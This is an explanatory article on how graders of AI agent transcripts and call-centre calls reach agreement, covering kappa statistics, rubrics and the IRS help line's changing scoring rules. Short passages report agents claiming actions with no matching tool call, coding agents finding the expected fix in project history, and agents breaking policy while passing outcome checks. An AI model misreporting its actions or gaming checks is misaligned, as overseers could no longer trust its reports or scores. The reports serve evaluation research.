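# How to get graders of long AI agent transcripts to agree, with lessons from call-centre auditing

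## What graders of transcripts do, and how their agreement is measured

Graders of transcripts read the record of a conversation or a piece of work and score it against written criteria. Call centres have graded recorded phone calls for decades, to find out what callers hear and to coach and rank the people who answer. Developers of AI agents now grade transcripts too. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as databases, web browsers and code interpreters, and it leaves a long record of what it did. People and language models score these records, and developers use the scores to rank agents and to decide which behaviour to reinforce in training. Two graders often score the same record differently, so both fields need ways to measure agreement and to find out why graders disagree.

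Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "transcript" for the complete record of one attempt at a task, including tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The attempt itself, or run for short, is called a "trial" by Anthropic and a "trajectory" in many papers. A grader is anyone or anything that scores a transcript, and a language model that does this is called a model judge. The grader uses a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with instructions for applying them. An aggregation rule then combines the scores on individual criteria into one overall score.

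### Two grading jobs

*Quality Call Framework quality checking*, a procedure from Services Australia, the agency that pays Australian welfare benefits, describes how its call-centre reviewers grade calls. The reviewer picks a recorded call at random from the current period, listens to it, and answers a yes-or-no question on each element of five standards, which include customer service, contact resolution and processing accuracy. After a "no", the reviewer marks the exact criterion that the call failed. The representative who took the call gets written feedback and can dispute the result through a supervisor.

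Before grading starts, someone has to design the form. *Monitor Quality*, US government guidance on running a contact centre, tells managers to choose the criteria that make a call successful, define measurable attributes for each, give each a weight in the total score, and put everything on one form for all reviewers. USAGov's *Creating a blueprint for quality* (2024) describes a government information line whose contract requires an overall score of at least 94 and whose monthly report ranks representatives by score.

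Here is an invented call of the kind such reviewers hear:

A woman rings a benefits line and, before anyone asks, gives her name, her address and the amount of her last payment. The representative thanks her, opens her record and tells her, correctly, that the next payment will arrive on Thursday. When she says she wants to contest a deduction, he says that deductions are annoying and gives her the phone number of the appeals office. She thanks him and hangs up.

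| Criterion | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The representative asks the required identity questions before disclosing anything | She volunteered her details; he asked nothing | Not met |
| A referral includes the office's phone number and opening hours | He gave the number only | Not met |
| The representative shows empathy | One remark about deductions | Arguable |

Real rubrics are stricter than a grader with no rulebook, who would probably pass the call on every line because the caller got the right date and left satisfied. *Quality Contact Framework quality checking*, a Services Australia guide for reviewers, gives a nearly identical example of a failed identity check, in which a frequent caller knows the usual questions and recites the answers unasked. USAGov counts a referral without opening hours as an incomplete call.

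Grading an agent run is a similar job with different evidence. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge to grade agents on 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone. The judge receives the goal, a screenshot from before each action, the actions, the final screen, the agent's answer and a list of criteria, 8.4 per task on average. For each criterion it returns true or false with a reason, and it is told to return true only on clear evidence. It also gives a verdict on the whole run. Four people graded 128 of the same runs on the same criteria.

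An invented run, shorter than most real ones:

1. A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel the later of two flights booked for 4 May.
2. The agent calls `get_bookings`. The result lists K71 at 9:00 and M20 at 15:00, with a refundable fare of $240 on M20.
3. The agent calls `cancel_booking` for M20. The result shows the cancellation and a pending refund of $240.
4. The agent's final message confirms the cancellation and the refund, and adds that a note about the change is now on the customer's account.

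| Criterion | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The database ends with M20 cancelled and K71 untouched | Result in step 3 | Met |
| The agent gets explicit confirmation before it cancels | The customer requested the cancellation; the agent never read the details back | Arguable |
| Every action that the final message reports appears among the tool calls | No tool call wrote a note | Not met |

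Real agents have made errors like the phantom note. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) describes an evaluation method of the same name that checks an agent's claims against its record. The paper reports that a code-writing agent used phrases such as "I've logged" on 8 of 50 turns with no matching tool call.

### Why agent runs need reading at all

A program can check the first criterion of the invented run by comparing the final database with the expected one. This check is inexpensive to run and gives the same result every time, and most agent benchmarks use nothing else. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which such results were misleading. Coding agents found, in the project's later history, the repair they were supposed to write. A scoring bug made one model look 16% worse than it was. Project maintainers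 would have rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs. Customer-service agents refunded or charged more than double the correct amount.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a run in which a customer with seven flight reservations asked an agent to find and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two, and τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, gave it a perfect 1.0. The researchers' tool, AgentPex, which extracts rules from the agent's instructions and has model judges check the run against them, gave it 85 out of 100. The agent had broken a rule four times by sending text and a tool call in the same message. It had also remarked that the itinerary "now makes more sense", despite a ban on subjective comments, and had never checked that the cancellations went through. These faults are not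 equally serious. The remark cost nobody money, and the missing check was a departure from a plan that a language model had predicted for the task.

How often a run with a passing result followed a faulty procedure depends on what counts as a fault. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) reports 240 runs on business tasks, of which 175 passed every check on the final numbers. Of those 175, 162 (92.6%) had at least one other deviation. All 162 still had one after the researchers dropped the check most likely to flag trivial deviations. But all 120 runs on the revenue task had a deviation, so a simple pass or fail on the full list of checks cannot tell better runs from worse ones on that task.

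Kirgis and colleagues answer several objections to reading transcripts. One is that benchmark designers could build better final checks, to which they reply that nobody foresees every shortcut. Another is that a success should count however the agent achieved it. They reply that a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a lucky shortcut may not work if the setting changes slightly. A more awkward objection is that using model judges to read enormous transcripts with complicated rubrics raises the same measurement problem again, this time for the judges. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. That seems right for a narrow criterion such as the phantom note. It is much less obvious for a criterion like empathy, and only agreement and accuracy figures can settle it.

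An outcome score records whether the task ended in the right state, and a step score records whether the actions along the way were acceptable. *trajectory-judge* (2026) gives a working list of step errors for a customer-support agent: a wrong tool, an invented argument, a skipped precondition, an ignored observation, a premature stop, and an unsupported claim. Its comparison judge receives only the goal and the final reply, so it cannot identify a faulty step, even though its instructions say that a right answer reached the wrong way is still a failure.

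Call centres have long scored both outcomes and compliance. The reviewer guide from Services Australia puts accurate information under "business outcomes" and the identity check under "compliance adherence". CMS, the agency that runs the US health insurance programme Medicare, had its contractors score calls separately on privacy, customer skills and knowledge. Separate scores help graders agree. If a rubric has only one box for "handled correctly", one grader will pass the invented call because the caller got the right date, and another will fail it because of the identity check, even though they agree on every fact.

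### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of transcripts to which two graders give the same score. It flatters graders who pass nearly everything, since two people who hand out passes at random will often coincide. Cohen's kappa subtracts that chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance if each grader kept the same pass rate but assigned passes at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and a negative value means the graders agree less often than they would by chance.

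Two graders who agree on 90 of 100 transcripts can have different kappas, depending on how many transcripts each passes. If each passes 90, they pass the same 85 and fail the same 5. By chance, both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both would fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so $p_e$ is 0.82 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each passes 50, they pass the same 45 and fail the same 45. Chance agreement falls to 0.50, and kappa rises to (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

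The lower kappa carries information, though some people take it as a defect of the statistic. In the first case each grader failed ten transcripts, but only five of those were the same. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting agreement on passes and on fails separately. With $a$ joint passes, $d$ joint fails and $b + c$ disagreements, these are $2a/(2a+b+c)$ and $2d/(2d+b+c)$. The first pair of graders scores 94% on passes and 50% on fails; the second scores 90% on both. The paper's data come from two examiners who decided whether dogs' eyes were sound enough for breeding. The examiners agreed on 88% of left eyes, yet kappa was 0.18, because they almost never both rejected the same eye. When the researchers rebalanced the data and kept agreement at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77.

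In call centres, passes far outnumber fails. The US health department's *performance data* show that Medicare's privacy score for calls was 97 or 98% in each month from April to June 2022. If 97% of individual calls pass, two graders can agree on 96 of 100 and still reach a kappa of only 0.31. That low kappa matters more to a manager who wants to find the bad calls than to one who only wants the average score.

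A kappa therefore means little without the pass rates beside it. Labels such as "substantial" for values above 0.6 don't help much either, because the cut-offs are "somewhat arbitrary", as Kowalska and colleagues put it. A lopsided pass rate also doesn't explain every low kappa. In iOSWorld, the model judge and the human graders agreed on 89% of whole runs, with a kappa of 0.77, and on 86% of single criteria, with a kappa of 0.69. Jang and colleagues attribute the lower kappa to the pass rate, because 67% of criteria were satisfied. But their pass rates imply chance agreement of about 56% on criteria and 53% on whole runs, and this difference explains only a small part of the gap in kappa. The rest comes from more frequent disagreement on single criteria.

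Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, which suits pass/fail scores but not a scale from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight. With squared weights, which are common, a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of graders and several kinds of scale. It also allows for missing scores, so it is convenient when each grader has read only some of the transcripts.

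For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between transcripts rather than from the graders or leftover error. Splitting the variation this way also shows how many graders a reliable score needs. The intraclass correlation has two versions, and readers need to know which one a paper reports. If one grader always scores exactly ten points below another, the "consistency" version is a perfect 1 because it ignores constant gaps between graders, while the "absolute agreement" version is lower.

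### Agreement is not accuracy

All these statistics compare graders with each other, whereas accuracy compares a grader with the truth or the best available substitute, such as an expert's score. Agreement limits how high graders' average accuracy can be, but guarantees very little accuracy. If a pass/fail question has a right answer and two graders disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Two graders who differ on 10 of 100 transcripts therefore make at least ten errors together, and their average accuracy cannot exceed 95%. On each of the other 90, they may both be right or both be wrong.

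τ-Bench Airline, an earlier relative of the benchmark in the reservations example, shows how consistent a wrong grade can be. Its grader is a program with an answer key. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks: in nine the expected actions contradicted the policy that the agent had to follow, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the average rate at which agents succeeded on all five of five attempts went from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some rise was bound to follow, because the search started from tasks that nearly every agent failed. The researchers also checked each suspect task by hand, however, and that check is the real evidence that the key was wrong.

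Services Australia's *Quality Call Framework* measures agreement and accuracy separately. Calibration measures how much reviewers vary in applying the standards. In a separate exercise, "Aim for Accuracy", a second reviewer rescores a graded call and records whether the first result was correct. The second score is also one reviewer's judgment, so the exercise measures accuracy only to the extent that the second review is better than the first. The human scores in iOSWorld have a similar limit, because only one of the four people scored each of the 128 runs. The judge's kappa of 0.77 therefore measures agreement with a single human per run and doesn't show how often two humans would have agreed.

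### Why graders disagree

Graders commonly disagree for five reasons: an unclear criterion, a difference in severity, missed evidence, missing expertise, and a real difference of judgment. These need different remedies, and a single kappa does not distinguish them.

In the invented run, it is unclear whether the customer's request counts as "explicit confirmation" or the agent must read the booking back first. Careful graders could defend either reading. PSA (2026), a public-sector union in New South Wales, raised a real case at a legal help line, where the quality criteria restrict staff to "approved sources", including websites they reach through the service's own pages. The union objected that links often break and staff then open the site by hand. A reviewer cannot tell from the wording whether a correct answer from a government site opened that way counts. Disagreements tend to cluster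 in certain kinds of criteria. In Jang and colleagues' data, the judge and the human graders differed on 15% of the 166 criteria about what the agent reported, and on none of the criteria about whether it had tapped or selected something, though there were only 27 of these. Designers can catch some weak criteria in advance. For *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated organisation, a correct run has to pass every check, and about seven deliberately wrong runs per task have to fail the checks written for them.

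Severity is a grader's steady tendency to score lower or higher than others, so most of a severe or lenient grader's disagreements go in the same direction. When Jang and colleagues tried other model judges on the 128 runs, the full-size GPT-5.4 failed 27 that the human graders had passed and passed only one that they had failed. Its kappa was 0.51, compared with 0.77 for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. *Call Calibration*, US government guidance last reviewed in 2012, tells managers to identify and warn anyone who scores by their own standards. A grader's severity can also change over months, which is one form of what graders call drift.

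Graders miss evidence more easily in agent runs than in phone calls. To catch the phantom note, a grader has to notice that something is absent from the record. The transcripts behind *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research projects, can exceed 4 million characters, and a model judge with an open-ended prompt reliably focuses on whatever stands out near the end. The researchers therefore make the judge fill in a section for every stage of the project. *CoworkerBench* requires the judge to quote its evidence, and a program looks up each quote. This catches invented evidence but not evidence the judge overlooked. The judge may also rule a check undecidable, which leaves the run unscored. Splitting the transcript into pieces can also cause errors. A variant of the iOSWorld judge that looked at one screenshot at a time wrongly accepted 188 criteria,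 compared with 79 for the judge that saw the whole run.

A grader can also see the evidence and not know what it means. The recited name and address in the invented call sound like a completed identity check to anyone who doesn't know the rule. Services Australia accredits reviewers before they may score, and they lose the accreditation if they do not complete a calibration call within three months. Graders of research runs may also need the expertise to redo the work, because unit errors or test data that leaked into training may show up only when someone recomputes a number. The judge in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* can run code for this reason.

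Some disagreement remains even with clear wording, full evidence and training. For example, the Services Australia guide asks reviewers whether the representative kept the conversation focused "without sounding dismissive". Two experienced reviewers who know the same rules can hear the same sentence differently, as callers would. A further instruction could raise agreement by forcing a single answer, but the score might then be a worse measure of how the call sounded to the caller. For criteria like this one, averaging several graders' scores may be more honest than rewriting the rubric until they agree.

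## The US tax help line: how the scoring rule changed the accuracy rate

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has run a free telephone help line since 1965. Its representatives handled more than 55 million calls in the budget year that ended in September 2003, and Congress wanted to know how often callers got the right answer. Between the 1980s and 2004, the agency changed how its graders listened to calls and the aggregation rule that turned their marks into a verdict on each call. For the same calls, a looser rule raised the accuracy rate by almost nine percentage points in 1989, and a new set of measures raised it by almost twenty for one kind of call in 2003.

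### How the graders listened

At first, managers did the grading. Rosage's *The Evolution of IRS Telephone Quality Measures* describes how a manager would sit next to a representative, listen in on selected calls and give feedback right after each one. This helped with coaching but was a poor way to measure quality, because representatives knew that someone was listening and could be more polite or more thorough than usual. Managers were also grading their own staff, and standards differed between managers and sites.

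Remote listening then let managers hear calls from their offices without warning anyone, so representatives had no reason to perform for them. The bias and the uneven standards remained. Batcher and Scheuren write in *The IRS Test Call Program* that the accuracy rates from local monitoring were generally very high and at odds with those of the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). GAO, the audit agency of Congress, had been phoning the help line with its own test questions.

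In 1988 the IRS adopted GAO's method. Staff in Washington phoned the help line, posed as taxpayers, asked a scripted question and recorded the reply. They marked on a computer which background questions the representative had asked and which facts the answer contained. A program, not the caller, then applied the scoring rule to decide whether the answer was correct. A right answer failed as a lucky guess if the representative had not asked the necessary background questions.

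Centralising the work did not immediately make the graders consistent. In the first season, the IRS borrowed 31 callers from other jobs and gave them little training. Batcher and Scheuren report that weekly accuracy rates for individual callers ranged from 64.1% to 90.4%. In 1989, eight permanent callers rehearsed the questions together and discussed problems every day. They still fell into two groups with different average rates, but the gap shrank from 12.5 percentage points in the second week to 0.6 at the end of the season. The callers also asked the questions, so some of the gap may have come from how they spoke on the phone rather than how they graded.

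Test calls had other weaknesses. They could cover questions of tax law but not questions about a caller's own account, because a fictitious taxpayer has no account. The IRS based many of the 1989 questions on transcripts of real callers' questions, but the calls were still artificial. The agency left out Alaska and Hawaii because representatives there could tell from the sound of the line that a call came from the mainland. Rosage writes that representatives elsewhere often learned to recognise the test callers, although the IRS changed the questions from time to time.

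That makes the later results hard to interpret. GAO's *Improvement in IRS' Telephone Assistor Accuracy* (1992) reports that accuracy on the test questions rose from 63% in 1989 to 88% in 1992. Managers and representatives credited much of the rise to a standard guide that told representatives which background questions to ask. This is plausible because the scoring rule required those same questions. But the number of division chiefs with numeric accuracy targets in their job expectations also rose, from 13 in 1989 to all 29 in 1991. Because the chiefs had targets to meet and staff could sometimes spot test calls, the rise may overstate how much accuracy improved for ordinary callers. In 1989, before most of the rise, Batcher and Scheuren had found the test results highly consistent with live monitoring at two sites and with transcripts of real conversations.

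The IRS opened a central review site in Philadelphia in 1997. Its reviewers, eight at first and later more than 50, listened to real calls at any site in the country, including calls about taxpayers' accounts. They all filled in the same form and had regular training in consistency. Later audits examined how consistent they were.

Because these reviewers listened live, they wasted time on silence and hold music, and they lost any call that a representative transferred to another site. Their notes were the only record, so when a site disputed a score, nobody could replay the call. By 2004 the IRS was testing recordings. Managers at the test sites could then listen to a disputed call themselves, and they dropped some objections they would otherwise have sent to Philadelphia. Graders of agent runs usually have this advantage from the start, because a second grader can read the transcript.

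### The 1989 dispute

GAO and the IRS wanted to avoid running rival surveys, so before the 1989 tax season they agreed on 62 test questions and what would count as a correct answer to each. GAO's *Monitoring the Accuracy and Administration of IRS' 1989 Test Call Survey* (1990) prints two of the questions with their scoring rules.

In one test question, a couple working in Germany want to sell their home in the United States. They have heard that they must replace it within two years and ask whether there is a way around the limit. A correct answer had to say that people in their position had four years from the sale and that they had to be living in the new home by then. An answer that missed either point was incorrect. A representative who made both points and also referred the couple to the right IRS booklet earned the higher grade of "correct and complete".

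The other question comes from someone whose father lost his job during the year and who asks whether the father must file a tax return. Here the rule was

$$\text{correct} = P_1 \land P_2 \land P_3 \land R_1 \land (R_2 \lor R_3)$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". The three $P$ terms are background questions about the father's unemployment benefits, his age and his filing status, which depends on whether he is married. $R_1$ is the answer that he must file. $R_2$ and $R_3$ are two reasons, of which the representative had to give at least one: the benefits are taxable, or his income is over the threshold. Of the 62 questions, 48 required at least one background question.

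About two weeks into the season, IRS officials decided that some of the failing answers were "not wrong". They created a third category, called "right", and added it to the two grades of correct answer when they reported accuracy. They argued that it would be unfair to tell Congress and the public that an answer was wrong if it would not necessarily lead to a faulty tax return. GAO replied that these answers were incomplete and could mislead people. On the home sale, the IRS was willing to accept an answer that gave only the time limit. A couple who relied on it could buy a house in time, move in too late and owe the tax.

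The choice of scoring rule changed the accuracy rate by 8.8 percentage points. In *Status of the 1989 Tax Return Filing Season*, Stathis (1989) testified for GAO that the IRS had reported 69.2% on the 29 questions released so far, while the agreed rule gave 60.4% for the same questions and period. She opposed changing the scoring so late in the test. GAO's *IRS' Telephone Assistance Program* (1989) also warned that inconsistent scoring standards put the validity of the results in question. In July the IRS promised that in the next season it would report only rates based on criteria both agencies had accepted.

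The two best-known figures from that season are GAO's 67.2% and the IRS's 62.8%. Both use the agreed criteria, so they don't represent the two sides of the dispute. They differ mainly because they cover different sets of calls.

| Calls | Scored by | Rule | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 questions, early in the season | IRS | Looser, with "right" answers added | 69.2% |
| The same questions and period | IRS | Agreed | 60.4% |
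| 577 test calls that GAO monitored | GAO | Agreed | 67.2% |
| The same 577 calls | IRS | Agreed | 65.8% |
| All 14,876 test calls | IRS | Agreed | 62.8% |

Changing the grader moved the accuracy rate on the 577 calls by 1.4 points. This was within sampling error, and GAO accepted the 62.8% figure as reliable. Changing the scoring rule had moved the rate by 8.8 points. The two comparisons used different sets of calls, so the ratio between them is rough, but in this case the rule clearly mattered much more than who applied it.

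The graders also disagreed more often than the small difference between their overall rates suggests. GAO and the IRS callers gave different verdicts on 60 of the 577 calls, usually because a representative had departed from the expected wording and the graders had to judge whether the reply was close enough. GAO was more lenient on 38 of these calls and stricter on 22, so most of the disagreements cancelled out in the average. The counts imply a kappa of about 0.77, which is good enough for a national rate but less reassuring if a representative's pay or ranking depends on one of the disputed calls.

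The IRS had a reasonable case for a third category. A rule with only two outcomes counts an incomplete answer the same as a false one, and Congress might well have wanted to know how many there were of each. The agency could have reported the third category separately. Instead, it added the category to the total after seeing which answers were failing. People who choose a rule at that stage can easily pick one that improves the result, even if they act in good faith, and readers can't tell whether they did.

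Even with a fixed scoring rule, accuracy rates from two years are not comparable if the questions change. The IRS rewrote most of its test for 1989, and the accuracy rate at the end of the season was 6.5 points lower than a year earlier. Batcher and Scheuren thought that service had got worse but could not separate the decline from the effect of the new questions. In a separate set of test calls that Stathis reports, overall accuracy rose only from 64% to 66%. But on the 11 questions that GAO used in both years, accuracy fell from 72% to 64%, mostly because of one question about a tax credit for low earners.

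### From one verdict to five measures

The reviewers in Philadelphia inherited a rule that gave a call a score of zero if the representative failed any criterion that applied to it. Rosage gives the example of a representative who answers the taxpayer's question correctly but forgets to give an identification number at the start. That call received the same score as one in which the taxpayer got false information.

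Under such a rule the pass rate depends heavily on the length of the checklist. Suppose that a representative meets each criterion 98% of the time and that the faults are independent. With $n$ criteria, the chance of a flawless call is

$$0.98^n$$

which is 82% for ten criteria and 67% for twenty. Real faults are not independent, since a careless representative makes several at once, but the tendency is the same. Two groups of equally careful people can get very different pass rates because one of them handles calls with more steps.

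The IRS replaced the single verdict with five measures:

- **Customer accuracy:** the taxpayer got the right answer.
- **Regulatory accuracy:** the representative followed the regulations under the tax code.
- **Procedural accuracy:** the representative followed the agency's internal procedures.
- **Timeliness:** the representative did not waste the taxpayer's time.
- **Professionalism:** the representative was courteous and professional.

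Each score is the number of criteria met divided by the number that applied to the call. The IRS called this "defects per opportunity". Rosage dates the change to the 2004 budget year, which began in October 2003. *Toll-Free Tax Law Assistance to Taxpayers Is Professional and Timely* (2003), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general that audits the IRS, dates it a year earlier and describes the first year's results as a baseline.

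Rosage applied the old rule and the new customer accuracy measure to the same data from 2003:

| Type of call | Pass/fail | Customer accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers' accounts | 68.43% (±0.44) | 88.15% (±0.30) | 19.72 points |
| Tax law | 80.10% (±0.66) | 81.97% (±0.63) | 1.87 points |

The rates rose because the IRS had moved all the criteria except one from customer accuracy to other measures. With a single criterion, a call still scores either 0% or 100% on customer accuracy, although the name "defects per opportunity" suggests that representatives now get partial credit.

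A call with a wrong answer failed under both rules, so the difference between the two columns is the share of calls in which the taxpayer got the right answer but the representative made some other mistake. Under the old rule, these calls made up about 62% of failures on account calls but only about 9% of failures on tax law calls.

Rosage explains that account calls involve many internal procedures, and that a representative can get one wrong without affecting the answer. TIGTA's description of the scoring supplies another reason. To score customer accuracy on tax law calls, reviewers also marked five criteria about how the representative had reached the answer, such as whether he or she had used the standard guide and asked all of its questions. A fault on any of the five made the answer inaccurate, so the new measure still contained a small pass/fail rule. An incomplete answer counted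 as wrong, much as it had under the rule that GAO defended in 1989. TIGTA's auditors scored a sample of calls this way and marked 69 answers as inaccurate. In 57 of those calls, the representative had skipped the guide or used only part of it.

The rise on account calls, from the old 68% to the new 88%, also came from the change in scoring rather than better service. In GAO's review of the 2004 tax season, customer accuracy on these calls was 88.1% in the first half of 2001 and 89.0% in the first half of 2004. The agency had probably known for some time that the scoring explained the gap, because GAO's 2002 review of its performance measures found that it already tracked a "correct response rate" alongside its overall quality score for both kinds of call.

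### The case for the stricter rule

Rosage thinks the new measures gave Congress a clearer picture, and they did show more clearly how often taxpayers got the right answer. She also grants that the old rule encouraged representatives to attend to detail, and there are other arguments for that rule.

Some procedures protect people, such as verifying the caller's social security number, which is one of the criteria Rosage mentions. A representative who reads out a correct balance to a stranger has given an accurate answer but seriously failed the call. The IRS reported customer accuracy, timeliness and professionalism to outsiders and kept the regulatory and procedural scores for internal use, so a fault that showed up only in those two scores would not have reached Congress.

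It can also be hard to tell a wrong answer from a procedural fault. TIGTA gives the hypothetical example of a father who learns about a credit for children after filing his tax return. The representative explains the credit well but does not mention that he must file an amended return. He files a second ordinary return instead, and the money arrives late. The auditors had found three calls with faults of this general kind, which they treated as procedural and left out of the accuracy rate. Counting them would have lowered the rate by about one point. Under the old rule, graders did not have to classify these faults, so they could not disagree about the classification.

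Averaging also has a weakness, because easy criteria pull the score up. In the IRS's own scores for early 2003, representatives scored 100%, after rounding, on professionalism and 94% on making sure that the taxpayer had understood the answer. Almost all representatives greet the caller, and the credit for doing so helps to hide the calls that left the taxpayer confused.

### Both rules applied to an agent run

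In this invented run, a customer tells an electricity supplier's agent that she moved out on 31 March but that her final bill runs to 14 April. The agent checks her account number and postcode and finds the meter reading for 31 March. It confirms the new end date with her and recalculates the bill, which results in a refund of $46. It tells her the amount and when the money will arrive. The supplier requires a note on the account after every change, but the agent doesn't write one.

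| Measure | Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1. The bill ends on 31 March | Met |
| Outcome | 2. The refund is $46 | Met |
| Outcome | 3. The agent tells the customer the right amount | Met |
| Safeguards | 4. The agent checks her identity before it opens the account | Met |
| Safeguards | 5. The agent gets her confirmation before it changes the bill | Met |
| Procedure | 6. The agent records the change under the code for a move | Met |
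| Procedure | 7. The agent writes a note on the account | Not met |
| Efficiency | 8. The agent repeats no tool call without a reason | Met |
| Communication | 9. The agent says when the refund will arrive | Met |
| Communication | 10. The agent writes politely and plainly | Met |

This run scores zero under the old IRS rule. With separate measures, it scores 50% on procedure and 100% on everything else, so a developer can see that the agent solved the customer's problem and that the missing note needs fixing.

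If the agent instead writes the note but skips the identity check, the old rule again gives zero. A plain average over the ten criteria also fails to distinguish the two runs. It gives both 90%, even though letting a stranger change someone's bill is far more serious than forgetting a note. Separate measures show the difference because the safeguards score falls to 50%. But if the developer publishes only the outcome score, the second run looks perfect.

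A mixed rule gives a sensible result for both runs. A run fails if the agent misses any criterion under outcome or safeguards, and the other five criteria produce a secondary score. The first run then passes with a secondary score of four out of five, and the second fails. As the child credit example shows, people will sometimes disagree about which criteria belong in the strict group. It is better to settle that once, when writing the rubric, than to leave each grader to decide alone.

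The choice of rule also affects how well graders appear to agree. Suppose two graders find no fault with a run, except that one thinks the agent's wording is too stiff to count as plain. Under the old rule they disagree about the entire run, and each extra criterion gives them another chance to do so. Under the mixed rule both pass the run, and their secondary scores differ by one criterion. The old rule can also hide disagreement. If one grader fails a run over the identity check and the other fails it over the note, their verdicts match although they disagree about what happened. Agreement on individual criteria therefore needs to be measured separately from agreement on the overall result.

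Developers should choose a scoring rule before anyone has seen the scores. Keeping the verdict on every criterion makes a later change of rule less damaging, because a program can apply the old and new rules to the same runs. Stathis and Rosage could each compare two rates for the same calls, which is why we can now tell how much of the change came from the rule.

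## The US tax help line: what audits of its reviewers found

The reviewers in Philadelphia all filled in the same form, but that does not guarantee consistent scores, so the IRS added rules and checks. TIGTA examined the reviewers' work in audits published in 2006 and 2019. The 2006 audit found few wrong scores but uneven evidence for the scores. In the 2019 audit, the auditors disagreed with the reviewers on 13 of 227 calls, and each time concluded that the reviewer had missed an error by the representative.

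### Rules and checks for reviewers

The IRS's *Embedded Quality (EQ) Program for Accounts Management, Campus Collection, Campus Examination* (2024), the part of the agency's manual that governs call reviews, settles many small questions in advance. A job aid for each type of call defines the criteria and gives examples, and reviewers mark each criterion as met, not met or not applicable. Several rules deal with cases that would otherwise divide careful graders:

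- Reviewers charge one error for each wrong decision. After a wrong turn, they grade the rest of the call by the procedures for the path that the representative took.
- On account calls, a wrong calculation counts against customer accuracy only if it is off by more than $5. A smaller mistake is a procedural error.
- For ten business days after most changes to the manual, representatives on the main help line can follow either the old procedure or the new one.
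- Reviewers cannot grade against training materials or locally written job aids.

The first rule would be useful for agent runs. If an agent opens the wrong customer's account at step 3 and works on it for twenty more steps, one grader may count one error and another may count twenty. Under the IRS rule, both would count one. That count wouldn't show that the agent had twenty chances to notice its mistake, so a rubric might need a separate criterion for failing to notice it.

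Reviewers have to explain every error they mark and, with few exceptions, cite the rule that the representative broke. If they fail a call on customer accuracy, they must also name at least one other failed criterion that caused the wrong answer.

The IRS also trains its reviewers and checks their work. Reviewers take courses in consistent scoring and work through practice cases, and the IRS holds consistency meetings, a form of calibration session. In 2006 the central review office also had a website with scoring guidelines, exercises and minutes of meetings. Its managers listened to calls with a reviewer and compared finished reviews with the reviewer's notes. Under the 2024 manual, a quality manager from the call sites checks the central reviewers' scoring within two days.

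A call site that still disagrees with a score can file a formal objection, which the IRS calls a rebuttal. If it succeeds, the reviewer changes the score and records the rebuttal as the reason. Under *No Longer Using a Turnaround Document for Rebuttals* (2026), an IRS update for the unit that verifies tax returns, staff there must argue each disputed criterion separately, cite the manual, and explain why any passage the reviewer cited does not apply. A wrong citation by the reviewer is not enough to overturn a score, which makes sense because the representative may have made the error anyway.

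Most of this pressure discourages reviewers from recording errors. A site has good reason to dispute an error it considers unfair, but little reason to report one the reviewer missed. According to the manual, the two-day check is meant to reduce rebuttals and errors charged incorrectly. Recording an error also takes more work, since it needs an explanation and a citation, while for a faultless call the reviewer enters "Correct" in the summary. The manual does require reviewers to identify all errors, and a manager who listens to the same call can catch one the reviewer missed. But reviewers who are too lenient may never be told.

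### The 2006 audit

For TIGTA's *Data Used to Report Toll-Free Telephone Quality Are Reliable* (2006), auditors compared 114 score records from the first half of 2005 with the reviewers' notes on the same calls. The reviewers still listened live, and the notes, which the IRS called transcripts, were the only evidence that the auditors could use. In 105 cases (92%) the notes supported the overall score. The other nine fell into three groups:

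- In two, the reviewer had failed to charge a customer accuracy error.
- In four, the notes held too little to judge whether the representative had answered correctly and completely.
- In three, the representative had followed the rules but, in the auditors' view, could have served the customer better.

In one call from the last group, a customer wanted a form for reporting dividends. The representative suggested Schedule D, and the customer agreed. Some dividends belong on Schedule B, so the auditors thought the representative should have asked what kind they were. The review office replied that the customer had agreed twice and was therefore satisfied, but customers who have to ask which form they need can't tell whether the answer is right.

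The reviewers took notes in very different ways. Some checked off each point in the guide to tax questions during the call, while others consulted the guide afterwards. They also differed in whether they wrote as they listened or waited until the end, and in whether they recorded almost every detail or only what they considered significant.

This last difference limits what the audit can show. Comparing scores with notes can reveal that a reviewer noted an error but forgot to count it in the score. It will often miss an error the reviewer didn't recognise, because the reviewer may well have left the remark out of the notes, which then support the mistaken score. The 92% therefore measures how well the scores matched the reviewers' own accounts of the calls, and the scores' accuracy may have been lower.

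The sample was also judgmental. The auditors drew 250 records at random, but they read them out of selection order and stopped after 114, so nobody can project the 92% to all reviews. The 92% also covers only the overall verdict on each call. Thirteen records had mistakes in procedural criteria, and 24 had mistakes in the general information about the call. The notes fully supported only 83 of the 114 records. The data were therefore weaker for measuring how often representatives broke a particular rule than for measuring the national accuracy rate.

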